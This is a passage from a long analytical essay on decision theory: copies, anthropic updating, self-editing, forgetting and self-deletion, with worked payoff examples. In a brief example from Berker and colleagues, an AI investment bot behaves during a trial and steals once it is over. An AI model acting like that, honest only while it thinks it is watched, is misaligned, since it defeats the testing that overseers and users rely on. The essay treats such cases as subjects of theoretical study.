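The complaint is more convincing if we add a sealed note beside the buttons that each woman can read, without penalty, to learn whether she is the original. An EDT agent that reads the note will press "sim" either way, because "sim" gives the original 1 rather than 0.9 and a copy 0.2 rather than 0.1. The agent can foresee this, so deciding to read the note is evidence that the original will press "sim" and that the agent is probably a copy. It therefore expects about 0.2 if it reads the note. If it leaves the note sealed, it will press "not sim" and get 0.9. It would give up almost 0.7 to have the note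 destroyed, even though reading it would have raised the original's payoff to 1. David Lewis accused EDT of treating the ostrich as rational, and Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) argues that there is a better case for this charge than Newcomb's problem. The sealed note seems to be a fairly clear case too.

The reader who compared the problem to global warming limited the comparison to one view of personal identity. If a person continues only where her body does, the copies are other people, and pressing "sim" gives the original 0.1 more. If a person continues wherever her memories and character do, each simulation has as good a claim as the original to be her. Pressing then replaces one future worth 0.9 with 1,001 futures worth about 0.2 on average. On that view, even a CDT agent that is confident it is the original has a reason to refuse, because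 pressing causes that change.

Armstrong's two kinds of selfish agent divide in a similar way. The psychologically selfish agent cares about whoever carries on its mind, so it would presumably go by the average and refuse. The physically selfish agent cares about one body, which might be any of the 1,001. It expects 201/1,001 from "sim" and only 0.9/1,001 from "not sim", because under "not sim" its body probably never exists. It therefore presses "sim" if it values not existing at zero, but it would refuse if it valued not existing at more than about 0.2.

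The claim that pressing "sim" harms nobody also depends on what happens to the copies. One reader asked what would happen if they received a horrible punishment instead of a small reward. Suppose each copy gets −100 for "sim" and −101 for "not sim". "Sim" still dominates, so a CDT agent presses it, but the original who does so gains 0.1 by creating 1,000 people who suffer. A purely selfish original would still press it, but one who cared about the copies would refuse, so the dominance argument shows only what is best for the person pressing.

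With the original payoffs, pressing seems right for someone who cares only about the money she herself will have. Refusing benefits nobody who would exist either way. The 0.9 looks attractive because refusing guarantees that she is the best-paid person in the puzzle, but it does this by preventing the worse-paid people from existing.

EDT's reasoning leads to stranger results in a variant pallas describes, where the computer runs the simulations a year later. Pressing "sim" would then be evidence that the date is a year later than it seems, as if the woman could choose which year it was.

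A well-known lottery scheme works in the same way. An agent buys a ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning and arranges for a computer to make a trillion copies of the agent if the ticket wins, then merge them after ten seconds. If the agent weights each outcome by the number of copies who experience it, it should be about 99.9% confident of finding itself a winner, even though the ticket's chance of winning is still one in a billion.

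One reader of *Simulation argument meets decision theory* suggested a more serious application. If people committed to simulating their ancestors, and gave every simulated person a pleasant afterlife, they would have reason to expect one themselves. Another reader replied that this was like destroying evidence about global warming. A third objected that it would be cruel, because a convincing simulation would have to include all the suffering in ordinary life. The first reader accepted this as a powerful moral objection but pointed out that it didn't show a mistake in the decision theory.

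### Can a copy's payoff be compared with the original's?

Other readers thought the puzzle was badly formed. One argued that identical agents cannot have different utility functions, and that a utility function should assign values to histories of the world, not to a history plus an identity. pallas then restated the payoffs in money. The original gets $10 for "sim" and $9 for "not sim", each copy gets $2 for "sim" and $1 for "not sim", and everyone wants as much money as possible for herself. In this version, they all have the same goal, and only what happens to each of them differs.

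Another reader doubted that anyone could average the payoffs of different selves. Suppose the original wants paperclips and will get either 10 or 9, while each copy is a human who will save either two million lives or one million. An agent that doesn't know which of these it is has no obvious way to compare 10 paperclips with two million lives.

This objection weakens the case for refusing more than the case for pressing. The expected payoff of 0.2 depends on putting the original's 1 and the copies' 0.2 on the same scale. The dominance argument compares only each person's own two payoffs, so it works even if payoffs can't be compared across people. But the objection is less convincing for exact copies than for a paperclip maximiser and a human. If a woman wants money and might be any of 1,001 people who want it equally, she can reasonably compare $10 with $2.

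A stricter version of the objection would rule out selfish preferences that refer to "me". The agent would then have to specify in advance whose payoffs matter, as a UDT agent does. That would make the puzzle easy, but it would no longer be about an agent that is selfish in this sense.

### When no choice looks right afterwards

Several readers suggested that the puzzle would be more interesting with the copies' payoffs reversed, so that a copy got 0.1 for "sim" and 0.2 for "not sim". "Sim" would then be better for the original and worse for a copy. A CDT agent would prefer "sim" only if it thought it was less than 50% likely to be a copy. If it expected to press "sim", it would conclude that it was almost certainly a copy and prefer "not sim", but if it expected to press "not sim", it would conclude that it was the original and prefer "sim".

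Randomising would help, but the right mixture depends on how the agent counts people. Let q be the probability that it presses "sim". Under the self-indication assumption, an agent gives more weight to possibilities that contain more people in its situation, so its chance of being a copy is 1,000q/(1 + 1,000q). This equals one half when q is 0.001. Under the self-sampling assumption, the agent first considers how likely each possibility is, then treats itself as a random person within that possibility. Its chance of being a copy is 1,000q/1,001, which equals one half when q is about 0.5. So a CDT agent might press "sim" once in a thousand times under the first assumption, or about half the time under the second.

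Chris Leong's evil genie puzzle has the same instability with much higher stakes. A genie offers someone a choice between a perfect life and being pelted with eggs. If it predicts she will wish for the perfect life, it creates many near-copies of her who face what seems to be the same choice but will suffer if they make that wish. Because the genie acts on a prediction, any near-copies already exist while the original is deciding.

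Suppose that if she wishes for the perfect life, the genie will also create 999 copies of her with miserable lives. A perfect life is worth 100, a miserable one −100, and being pelted with eggs −1. Her expected payoff is then (100 − 99,900)/1,000 = −99.8 if she wishes for the perfect life and −1 if she asks for the eggs. EDT agents choose the eggs, as do UDT agents that count everyone equally.

She will regret either choice. Once she has asked for the eggs, she knows that she is the original and that there are no near-copies, so it seems she could have had the perfect life. But if she has wished for the perfect life, she is 99.9% sure she is a near-copy and would rather have asked for the eggs.

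The first regret is weaker than it looks because it relies on imagining that she makes the other wish while the genie's prediction stays the same. If the genie predicts perfectly, nobody can get a perfect life without the near-copies existing. A CDT agent would still consider the regret reasonable, because her wish cannot causally affect the genie's prediction.

Leong raised a related worry about who counts. A person wakes in a red room and must choose between two options:

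- Option A gives her 100 and takes 10 from each of 99 near-copies in other rooms.
- Option B gives her 50 and takes nothing from anyone.

The other rooms are not red, so she knows who she is. If she is selfish, she chooses A. Now suppose there is also an option C, under which everyone loses 1,000. If Omega predicts that she will choose C, it paints every room red and gives all the near-copies her memories. She would never choose C, but because it is available, there is at least one policy under which she could be any of the hundred people. That might seem to be a reason to choose B.

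A defender of UDT replied that C should make no difference, and that the choice should depend on how much the agent cared about inexact copies before the experiment. If she gives each inexact copy a weight of w relative to herself, A is worth 100 − 990w and B is worth 50, so B is better when w is above about 5%. This reply works, but UDT does not specify w, so the agent has to supply it.

### Ten sleepers

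The same defender pointed out that this kind of regret can arise without copying or prediction. Experimenters tell ten selfish people the rules, put them to sleep, then wake one at random and offer that person a choice of two buttons. Button 1 gives the person a mild electric shock, and then everyone goes home. Button 2 gives the person a candy bar, but the experimenters then wake the other nine in separate rooms and offer them what looks like the same choice. For these nine, button 1 does nothing and button 2 gives a shock.

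Say the candy bar is worth 1 and the shock −1. If everyone's rule is to press button 1, one person gets a shock and the other nine get nothing, an average of −0.1 per person. If everyone's rule is to press button 2, one person gets a candy bar and nine get shocks, an average of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. UDT therefore recommends button 1.

Someone who wakes and knows that everyone follows this rule can work out that she is the first, because the experimenters would never wake anyone else. She can choose a shock or a candy bar. If she takes the candy bar, the other nine will wake, press button 1 and come to no harm, so the shock she accepts by following the rule no longer protects anyone.

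Leong correctly objected that if the ten people are unrelated, someone who presses button 1 can't conclude that she was the first to wake, since the first might have pressed button 2. She can conclude that only if she knows that the others share her rule, or if they are similar enough to her that her own choice is good evidence of theirs.

Neither simple rule is a Nash equilibrium, because one selfish person could gain by departing from it alone. The table also includes two rules that use independent randomness, with all payoffs judged from before the experiment:

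| Everyone's rule | Average payoff | The most that one selfish person could expect by departing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Always press button 1 | −0.1 | 0.1, by pressing button 2 |
| Press button 2 one time in nine | −0.089 | 0, by always pressing button 2 |
| Press button 2 two times in nine | −0.1 | −0.1, so no gain |
| Always press button 2 | −0.8 | −0.1, by pressing button 1 |

The best shared rule is to press button 2 with probability 1/9, and a UDT agent that could randomise would adopt it. If all ten people cared about the group's total, nobody would have a reason to depart from this rule. Selfish people would depart from it, so in equilibrium they press button 2 twice as often.

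This fits the defender's general view that UDT's recommendations are equilibria when everyone has the same preferences over outcomes, but may not be when people are selfish and cooperate only because their positions are symmetric. The twin prisoner's dilemma is another such case, but there UDT improves on the selfish equilibrium much more than it does here. The selfish equilibrium here averages −0.1, the same as always pressing button 1 and only slightly worse than the best rule.

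### Should an agent update on its own existence?

A woman who refuses to press "sim" treats her choice as evidence about who she is. Benja Fallenstein devised a case in which an agent treats its choice as evidence about the fate of humanity.

Omega puts someone into suspension and wakes her in 2100. It gives her a button that will have her tortured if she presses it. It tells her that either humanity is flourishing and Omega predicted that she would press the button, or humanity has died out and Omega predicted that she wouldn't. In any other situation, Omega would have woken her without offering the button.

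Fallenstein treats the two futures as equally likely. Suppose that Omega's predictions are wrong 1% of the time, that humanity's survival has a value of 1,000, and that torture has a value of −1. If the agent plans to press the button and updates on having received it, she is 99% confident that humanity survived, so her expected value is 990 − 1 = 989. If she plans not to press it, she is only 1% confident, so her expected value is 10. By this reasoning, she should choose torture to save humanity.

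But the button has no effect on whether humanity survives. Before she wakes, the chance of survival is 50% under either policy. Pressing is worth 500 − 0.5 = 499.5, because she has a 50% chance of receiving the button, and not pressing is worth 500. Fallenstein concludes that she should not press, and that agents should choose policies without updating in this way. *SUDT* presents Fallenstein's simplified version of UDT for choosing such policies.

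One reader replied that pressing the button still seemed right for anyone who would take one box in Newcomb's problem. Another answered by asking which policy she would commit to in advance. Committing to one box leads the predictor to fill it, but committing to press the button changes only which people in which future receive it.

The example counts against combining updating with EDT, not against updating alone. A CDT agent that updated on receiving the button would hold its credence in humanity's survival fixed while comparing its options. It would then expect to lose 1 and gain nothing by pressing, so it would refuse. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), by DiGiovanni, defends even the combination. It argues that rules for updating on one's existence, such as the self-indication assumption, have their own justification as rules about what to believe, so working badly with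 EDT does not by itself show that the beliefs are wrong. This seems right about belief, but someone who accepts it still needs a reason to choose torture when humanity's prospects are the same either way.

Fallenstein also considers interpreting updating as indifference, where an agent gives a utility of zero to worlds in which it doesn't exist as a conscious observer, instead of ruling them out. This doesn't help, because with the numbers above, pressing is worth about 494.5 and not pressing is worth 5. It also means that the agent's decision can depend on where zero is set on the utility scale. In ordinary decision theory, adding the same amount to every utility never changes what an agent should do. But if worlds without the agent stay at zero, adding 10 to all the others could change whether it should bring itself into existence.

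Agents that don't exist can still matter if someone predicts what they would do. In a version of Counterfactual Mugging, the coin toss happened a million years ago, and Omega would have made the sky green after the opposite result. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so nobody ever had a motive to rewrite themselves into someone who pays. Fallenstein once thought people therefore shouldn't pay, but later changed this view. If the coin had landed the other way, nobody would ever have seen a blue sky, but Omega could still have predicted what someone who saw one would decide, and acted on that prediction. Some readers doubted that Omega could predict this without running the person's mind and so bringing them into existence. Fallenstein replied that a person's past writings can be enough for a confident guess.

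*You're in Newcomb's Box* applies similar reasoning to human beings. Natural selection produces people whose traits lead to many descendants. The post suggests that any theory that recommends taking one box also seems to recommend having as many children as possible, since people who wouldn't are less likely to have existed.

Even if someone accepts that reasoning, the conclusion may not follow. Suppose a person values existing at 100, not existing at zero, and having many more children than they want at −10. Having the children is then better only if a policy of declining would have made the person at least 10% less likely to exist. Omega predicts individual decisions, whereas natural selection works through the reproductive success of ancestors, most of whom never faced a choice about modern contraception. A person's decision today is therefore probably much weaker evidence about whether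 they would have been born than it would be if Omega had predicted it.

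## When does changing or erasing part of oneself alter the outcome?

Dai's egoist, Dr. Evil and the CDT agent facing its twin would all have gained by editing themselves in advance. Whether an edit helps depends on when the agent makes it and how many copies receive it.

### Three times to make the same edit

Suppose an agent's code makes it cooperate with its copy in the twin prisoner's dilemma. As before, each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Someone then offers an edit that makes whoever receives it defect.

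If the offer comes before the copying, both copies inherit the edit. Accepting would cause both to defect and each get 1 instead of 3, so every theory, including CDT, recommends declining.

If the offer comes after the copying and only one copy gets it, the other will cooperate regardless. The copy with the offer gets 5 by accepting and 3 by declining. Selfish CDT and EDT agents both accept, because the other copy makes no choice that could be correlated with theirs. A UDT agent that counts both copies equally declines if a coin decided who got the offer, since a policy of accepting is worth (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 and declining is worth 3. If it gave itself a probability p of being the copy with the offer, accepting would be worth 5p, so it would accept only if p were above 60%.

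If both copies get the offer after the copying, they face the same decision about the edit. A CDT agent treats the other copy's decision as fixed, so it expects to get 2 more by accepting if the other declines and 1 more if the other accepts. Both copies therefore accept and get 1 each. EDT, FDT and UDT agents recognise that both copies will give the same answer, so they decline and get 3 each.

| When the offer comes | If declined | If accepted | CDT, selfish | EDT, selfish | UDT, counts both equally |
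|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 3 each | 1 each | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| After copying, to one copy picked at random | 3 each | 5 and 0 | Accepts | Accepts | Declines |
| After copying, to both | 3 each | 1 each | Accepts | Declines | Declines |

A copy may not know whether the other copy has the same offer. If a selfish EDT agent assigns probability s to the other having the offer, and expects the other to cooperate otherwise, then accepting is worth s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s to the agent and declining is worth 3. The agent therefore accepts if s is below one half.

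In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) accept that if a programmer can change an agent's code after the copying but before the agent acts, CDT correctly advises making that agent defect. But a programmer who is writing the code that both copies will run should not make it follow CDT. The edit in the first situation changes one copy and leaves the other alone, which is the kind of outside intervention that CDT's "do" operator describes. A copy deciding for itself is not intervening from outside, because it decides by running the code it shares with the other copy.

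The programmer's advantage depends on being the only programmer. If each copy had its own programmer, and the two programmers reasoned alike, they would face a twin dilemma themselves. Both would reprogram their agents to defect, and both agents would get 1.

### The theory a CDT agent would adopt

A CDT agent that expects to face its copy has a good reason to stop following CDT before it is copied, but not afterward. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that can edit itself at time 1, is copied at time 2, can edit itself again at time 3, and plays against its copy at time 4. With the payoffs used here, the agent gains 2 by making itself cooperative at time 1. If it doesn't, each copy refuses the same edit at time 3, because it expects the other to defect and would get 0 instead of 1 by cooperating alone. The agent's preferences are the same at both times, but an edit at time 3 no longer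 affects the other copy.

The outcome also depends on what the agent changes. Suppose that at time 1 the agent installs a device that forces it to cooperate, but leaves the rest of its reasoning unchanged. Each copy is still a CDT agent, so at time 3 it will remove the device if it can. If the agent instead replaces its whole way of deciding, the copies won't want to undo the change.

According to Soares and Fallenstein, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself at time t would choose to follow, from then on, whatever plan had the best causal consequences as judged at time t. Writers on decision theory call the result "Son of CDT". *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* generalises the idea to any theory X whose followers update on what they observe. An agent following "Son of X" commits at the earliest opportunity to the policy that is best by its beliefs at that time.

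Suppose someone copies a CDT agent at noon. At 1 p.m. both copies can rewrite themselves, and at 2 p.m. someone copies each of them again. The four resulting agents have the same code. Each plays the twin dilemma against one of the others and knows when the two of them separated. Two agents that separated at 2 p.m. cooperate and get 3 each, but two that separated at noon defect and get 1 each.

At 1 p.m., the agent works out the effects of its new code. Later copies will inherit the code, so if it cooperates with them, they will cooperate too. But the code has no effect on the copy made at noon, which is writing its own code in another room. Cooperating with that copy or its descendants therefore looks like a pure loss of 1 or 2, so the agent writes an exception for them. The copy in the other room makes the same calculation and writes the same exception.

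FDT agents get 3 in every pairing, so a pair of CDT agents would do better to adopt FDT together. But a CDT agent at 1 p.m. doesn't think it is choosing for a pair. If it is sure that it will never meet the copy made at noon, or anyone else who relies on older information about its code, it has no causal reason to include the exception or to leave it out.

The same exception applies to predictors. Arbital's *Son of CDT* explains that a successor written by a CDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem if Omega examined the successor after it was written. If Omega instead examined the original CDT agent and predicted the successor's choice from that, the successor takes both boxes. Any further agents it builds inherit the same cut-off, the moment when the first CDT agent wrote the code, however long ago that was. This leaves them vulnerable to anyone who kept the original code.

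Soares and Fallenstein argue against relying on sufficiently intelligent machines to find and fix the faults in their own decision theory. They say such a system would fix only what looks like a fault by its current standards. A CDT agent at 1 p.m., for example, doesn't consider it a fault to defect against its noon copy.

They add that EDT is unstable for similar reasons, though its cut-off concerns what the agent knows. Son of EDT still acts on what it learned before the edit, whereas Son of CDT ignores correlations that are older than the edit. Suppose a coin decides which copy moves first, and the second hears what the first did. An EDT agent that commits itself beforehand chooses to cooperate in both positions, but one that commits itself only after hearing that the other copy has cooperated chooses to defect.

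### Forgetting one's role

An agent can sometimes gain by erasing what it has learned. In the guard-inmate dilemma, joint cooperation gives the two roles 3 and 4, and joint defection gives them −1 and 0. Agents that count only their own role's payoff may defect after reading notes that state their roles. If someone destroys both notes before the copies read them, the copies have identical inputs again. An EDT agent, or one that follows FDT's published formula, then expects 3.5 from joint cooperation and −0.5 from joint defection, so it cooperates. Before the copying, such an agent would give up to 4 to have the notes destroyed.

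Destroying the notes doesn't help CDT agents. If q is the probability that the other copy cooperates, a CDT agent that doesn't know its role values cooperating at 8q − 4.5 and defecting at 6q − 0.5. Defecting is better by 4 − 2q, the same margin as when the agent knew its role. Destroying the notes makes the two copies' choices match, but this only benefits an agent that takes the match into account.

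If only one copy forgets its role, both still defect. Suppose someone picks a copy at random and destroys its note, and both copies know that the other note has been read. The copy without a note thinks it is equally likely to be the guard or the inmate, but it can predict that the informed copy will defect. If it cooperates, it gets −5 as the inmate or −4 as the guard, an average of −4.5. If it defects, it expects −0.5, the same as it would have expected with the note.

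Giving both copies the same false belief doesn't lead them to cooperate either, because they have to know that they are in the same position. If both became convinced that they were the guard, their inputs would match and so would their choices, but each would think that the other had read "inmate". An agent following FDT's published formula and counting only its own payoff would therefore treat the other's action as independent of its own and defect.

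*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies forgetting as a strategy, using an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories in full view of the other players. In one example, a mafia extorts a different business each day. The owner offers a high or low payment, and the mafia either accepts it or kills the owner. The owners aren't sure whether the mafia is reckless enough to kill anyone who offers a low payment. A rational mafia would accept a low payment if only that day mattered, but it would kill to frighten later owners, so every owner offers a high payment.

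An owner who takes the pill alone gains nothing, because the mafia will still kill him as a warning to the rest. If all the owners take it together while the mafia watches, the mafia has nobody left to frighten, so it accepts the low payments they offer. Forgetting works here by removing a reason to make threats, whereas with copies it works by making their inputs the same. In both cases, everyone who would otherwise act on the information has to lose it.

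The outcome also depends on whether the other copies can see that one has forgotten. Suppose the guard and the inmate have already read their notes, and each can take a pill that erases its memory of its role. If each can see whether the other has taken the pill, taking it is safe, because if only one does, both defect, as they would have done anyway. If both take it, EDT agents cooperate and get 3 and 4. So even a copy that considers the other's decision independent of its own has a reason to take the pill.

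If the copies can't see each other's pills, a copy that has forgotten its role must guess whether the other has too. If the probability that it has is t, cooperating is worth 3.5t − 4.5(1 − t) = 8t − 4.5, while defecting is worth −0.5 either way, so cooperating is better only if t is above one half. But if copies that take the pill do cooperate, a guard that secretly still remembers its role can defect and get 6 instead of 4. The decision to forget is then another prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the first.

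Schlegel and Sun think that programs could solve this problem better than humans, who cannot prove that they have forgotten something. A program could keep a hidden copy of its memory, but special hardware can run the program in isolation and prove to outsiders which code it ran, including code that deletes the program's secrets. The proof depends on the hardware's security, which has known weaknesses.

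### Who needs to forget?

Forgetting can substitute for a commitment that an agent can't make. Schlegel and Sun illustrate this with a problem they credit to Wei Dai. A pharmacist sells a product to the same customer on two days. The most he would pay is the same on both days and is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. If the pharmacist remembers the first day, she can infer from a sale that the customer will pay more. In equilibrium, she charges 0.3 on the first day. On the second day, she charges 0.6 if he bought on the first and 0.3 if he didn't. The customer can foresee this, so he buys on the first day only if the product is worth at least 0.6 to him.

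The pharmacist earns 0.45 per customer on average, because the 40% of customers who value the product at 0.6 or more pay 0.9 over the two days, and the 30% who value it between 0.3 and 0.6 pay 0.3 on the second day (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45). If she forgets the customer overnight, she charges 0.5 each day, half of all customers buy on both days, and she earns 0.5 on average. She could earn the same by committing to a fixed price, but forgetting removes the temptation to break that commitment.

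The pharmacist has no copy, but her position is close to that of the CDT agent before copying. Each foresees that a later self will act on its own view of what is best and leave the earlier self worse off.

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a player gains from perfect memory. In a game with only one player, remembering more never makes the best strategy worse, because a strategy can ignore what the player remembers. This is why a policy chooser doesn't need to erase its knowledge of its role in the guard-inmate dilemma, provided it counts both roles' payoffs equally. It can read the note and still follow its policy of cooperating. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that chooses policies can always imitate one that acts on its observations, but not the other way round. A policy chooser that counts only its own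 role's payoff would still gain from having both notes destroyed.

Berker and colleagues found that more memory can hurt even a lone player if the player judges each decision separately. In one of their games, a forgetful player has only one stable strategy under either CDT or EDT, with a payoff of 1. With perfect memory, the player gains a second stable strategy that brings almost nothing. In this strategy, the player avoids a promising situation because it expects to act badly there, and since it never gets there, nothing in the theory requires it to correct the plan. The forgetful player can't make this mistake because it can't tell its situations apart and must follow one rule in all of them.

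When other players are involved, even an agent that could choose the best policy may benefit from a poor memory. Berker and colleagues describe Alice, who is considering an investment bot called Bobble that comes with a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, Alice leaves with her money and a little compensation. If it behaves, it gets her money and can either invest it for her or steal it. A Bobble with perfect memory would behave during the trial and steal afterwards, so Alice refuses to deal with it and both lose. A Bobble that can't tell whether the trial is over would risk exposing itself by cheating, so it behaves both times and Alice can trust it.

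The forgetful Bobble is in much the same position as two copies without notes, since it will act the same way after the trial as during it. A Bobble with perfect memory could earn Alice's trust by adopting a policy of honesty, but only if she could check that it had adopted one. Forgetting is therefore useful to a policy chooser when others can check what it remembers more easily than which policy it has adopted.

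Erasure can also make an agent worse off. Copies that must choose differently, as in Dai's $10 problem, need the numbered labels that erasure would remove. An agent that doesn't know which kind of problem it will face should be reluctant to erase its labels.

### Choosing a belief before the copying

An agent could give itself a belief instead of losing information. In *Two ways of evaluating rationality*, Pruss (2023) imagines learning that someone is about to clone him, memories included. Tomorrow he and the clone will both seem to remember getting this news. Like Elga, he thinks each should then assign a probability of one half to being the original.

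Suppose that before the cloning, Pruss can force himself to believe unshakeably that he is the original. The clone will have the same belief and will be wrong. If all that counts is how much truth Pruss himself will have, he should do it, because his own belief will be true. He concludes that we should be cautious about inferring what it is rational to think now from which policy it would have been rational to adopt.

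One commenter replied that he should care about the clone's accuracy as well as his own. If both men give probability c to being the original, then by a standard measure of error, the original's error is (1 − c)² and the clone's is c². The original's error alone is smallest when c is 1, while the sum of the two is smallest when c is one half. If the clone's error counts w times as much as the original's, the best value of c is 1/(1 + w), so a weight of one tenth gives a credence of about 91%.

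Pruss answered that he has very little reason to care about someone as he cares about himself just because that person has his memories. He imagined an exact duplicate from a distant galaxy, whose life had matched his by coincidence, and thought he need not care about that man in this way. He also argued that concern for the accuracy of other people's beliefs belongs to morality, not to the rationality of belief.

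The same commenter later proposed a simpler explanation. Before the cloning, Pruss knows that he is the original, and afterwards he doesn't. Forcing the belief on himself lets him keep knowledge he would otherwise lose. If he can't do so, one half is the best probability he can assign with the information he has left. This explains why the two answers differ without making either of them irrational, but it doesn't help the man who wakes up with the belief and wonders whether it is true, because he knows that his clone feels just as certain.

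The edit also has practical consequences. If Dr. Evil had forced himself to believe that he was the original, both he and Dup would have refused to surrender. Dr. Evil would have kept his battlestation, and Dup would have been tortured while certain that he was safe. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the belief would change nothing, because both positions have the same payoffs.

### When is it foolish to avoid information?

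An agent that pays to destroy its own role note may look like Lewis's ostrich, which hides from bad news. Isaacs and Levinstein give two cases that help separate good reasons for avoiding information from bad ones.

In the first case, kidnappers toss a fair coin in private. They will free John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. He then spends two rounds in a cell, and a light flashes in each. The light has a 90% chance of being green if the coin landed heads and red if it landed tails. When John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light is also red. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is sure that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

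John sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he is someone who pays, this might be the second round and the light might be red only because he rigged it, so the red light is weaker evidence of tails. EDT therefore recommends paying. But the coin has already landed and paying won't prevent the torture, so CDT and FDT both recommend keeping the dollar.

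Some philosophers would dispute the calculation because they hold that seeing red now tells John only that he sees red at least once. On that view, paying doesn't lower his credence in torture. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this dispute by making one of the two lights bright and the other dim, in a random order, so that John never has the same experience twice. His credence in torture is then 90% if he doesn't pay and about 87% if he does, and EDT still recommends paying. They add that a version with twins who are sure to choose alike would work without memory loss.

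In their second case, the agent faces Newcomb's problem, but the experimenters will reveal what is in the closed box unless the agent pays them $1. An EDT agent that learned the contents would take both boxes whatever it saw. The predictor would foresee this and leave the closed box empty. So the agent pays to stay ignorant, takes only the closed box, and probably gets the million. Isaacs and Levinstein find this less troubling than John's payment, because the agent is preventing a later choice that it already considers a mistake, while John's payment affects no later choice that matters to him.

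Destroying the notes in the guard-inmate dilemma resembles the second case, but it is easier to defend. A CDT agent choosing beforehand for two EDT copies would also destroy the notes, because doing so causes both copies to act differently and receive 4 more each. Destroying the sealed note beside the "sim" button can't be defended this way, because it makes the original worse off and only improves what she expects.

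### Deleting oneself

The most extreme change is to erase oneself entirely. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) examines this for a single idealised agent, such as AIXI, without copies. It treats death as the end of all reward, which is equivalent to receiving zero reward from then on. Such an agent therefore avoids death if its rewards are positive and seeks it if they are negative.

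Another reason for a copy to delete itself could be to leave more for the others. Suppose two copies must share limited resources. If both stay, each gets 1. If one deletes itself, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. If someone numbers the copies, the rule "delete yourself if you are number 2" is worth (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 to an agent that expects to be either copy with equal probability, compared with 1 if both stay. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.5 before the copying to install the rule.

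Once copy 2 knows its number, it gets 1 by staying and 0 by deleting itself. If it is selfish, it stays under both CDT and EDT. If it follows UDT and counts both copies equally, it deletes itself. This is the same conflict as in Dai's transfer case, except that here the sacrificing copy gives up everything it has.

Without numbers, the copies can't agree on which of them should go. If each deletes itself with probability d, using independent randomness, each can expect:

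(1 − d)² × 1 + d(1 − d) × 3 = 1 + d − 2d²

The expected payoff per copy is highest, at 1.125, when each copy deletes itself with probability d = 1/4. Both copies then survive with probability 9/16, one survives with probability 6/16, and both delete themselves with probability 1/16. A selfish CDT agent would never adopt this rule after the copying, because if the other copy followed it, staying would be worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 and deletion would be worth nothing.

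An EDT agent might adopt the rule because it would expect its copy to adopt it too. But if its own coin toss then required it to delete itself, it would have new information and the same reason to stay as anyone else. The rule works only if the agent can't reconsider after the toss.

All these figures assume that deletion is worth 0. If it is worth −x instead, the rule for numbered copies is worth (3 − x)/2, which is better than 1 only if x is less than 1. The zero point matters here for the same reason as it does for AIXI. If each copy that stayed received 2 less, both would get −1 if they both stayed, a lone survivor would get 1, and a deleted copy would still get 0. Even a selfish copy 2 would then prefer deletion if it expected copy 1 to stay.

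It is also debatable whether a deleted copy loses anything. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that if welfare consists in achieving one's goals, two copies with the same commitments have the same interests. Deleting one need not harm those interests, because the other will carry on the same projects. Once the copies have had different experiences, deleting one could destroy something the other lacks, and the possible loss grows as they diverge. The argument does not cover agents that care about the survival of their own particular copy, or theories that base welfare on feeling, which may count each copy separately.

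If the copies share one set of interests, copy 2 has a reason to delete itself even after it learns its number. Even CDT recommends this, because the deletion causes their shared self to get 3 instead of 1. Unnumbered copies should also accept a greater risk that both are deleted. If their shared self gets 1 when both stay, 3 when one does and 0 when neither does, the best probability of deletion rises from 25% to 40%, with an expected payoff of 1.8. These figures apply only just after the copying. An agent that plans to have one copy delete itself should arrange for this to happen early, before that copy has anything of its own to lose.

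## What if the situation was built from the agent's original code?

When an agent rewrites itself after Omega has copied it, the copy keeps running the old code. This can give even a UDT agent a reason to rewrite itself.

The 2015 forum post *Identity and quining in UDT* illustrates this with the "UDT anti-Newcomb problem". As in Newcomb's problem, one box always holds $1,000, and Omega decides whether to put $1,000,000 in the other. But here Omega simulates a UDT agent in the player's place, whoever is playing, instead of predicting the player's own choice. It fills the second box only if the simulated agent takes that box alone.

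A UDT player finds its own code in Omega's simulation, so it reasons as it would in Newcomb's problem. The simulated agent makes the same choice as the player, so the player gets $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both. It therefore takes one box. A CDT player can work out that the simulated agent takes one box, so it takes both and gets $1,001,000.

Suppose the UDT player is offered the chance to turn itself into a CDT agent on its way to the game. If the simulated agent gets no such offer, the player gains $1,000 by accepting. If the simulated agent gets the same offer, the player declines, because if it accepted, the simulated agent would too, the second box would be empty, and the player would get only $1,000. The post concludes that UDT is not reflectively consistent.

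The forum user drnickbone described this problem in 2012, in *Problematic Problems for TDT*, with timeless decision theory (TDT) in place of UDT. In that version, the visible box can hold any amount up to $1,000,000, so other players can get up to twice as much as a TDT agent.

The second problem in the same post has ten boxes, and each player may take only one. Omega simulates a TDT agent many times and puts $1,000,000 in the box that the agent is least likely to choose. If several boxes tie, it uses the one with the lowest number. A TDT agent never has more than a 10% chance of winning, because the least likely of ten boxes can't have a higher probability than that. Its best plan is to choose each box with equal probability, which puts the money in box 1. Anyone else can work this out and win by taking box 1.

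Whether this matters in practice depends partly on how often agents meet such problems. With $1,000 in the visible box, a UDT agent gets $999,000 more than a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem and $1,000 less in the anti-Newcomb problem. If an agent meets a mix of the two, UDT does better overall when more than one in a thousand are Newcomb's problem. The ten-box problem costs a UDT agent $900,000 on average, so in a mix of that and Newcomb's problem, more than about 47% would have to be Newcomb's problem for UDT to do better.

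### Can a small difference in the code help?

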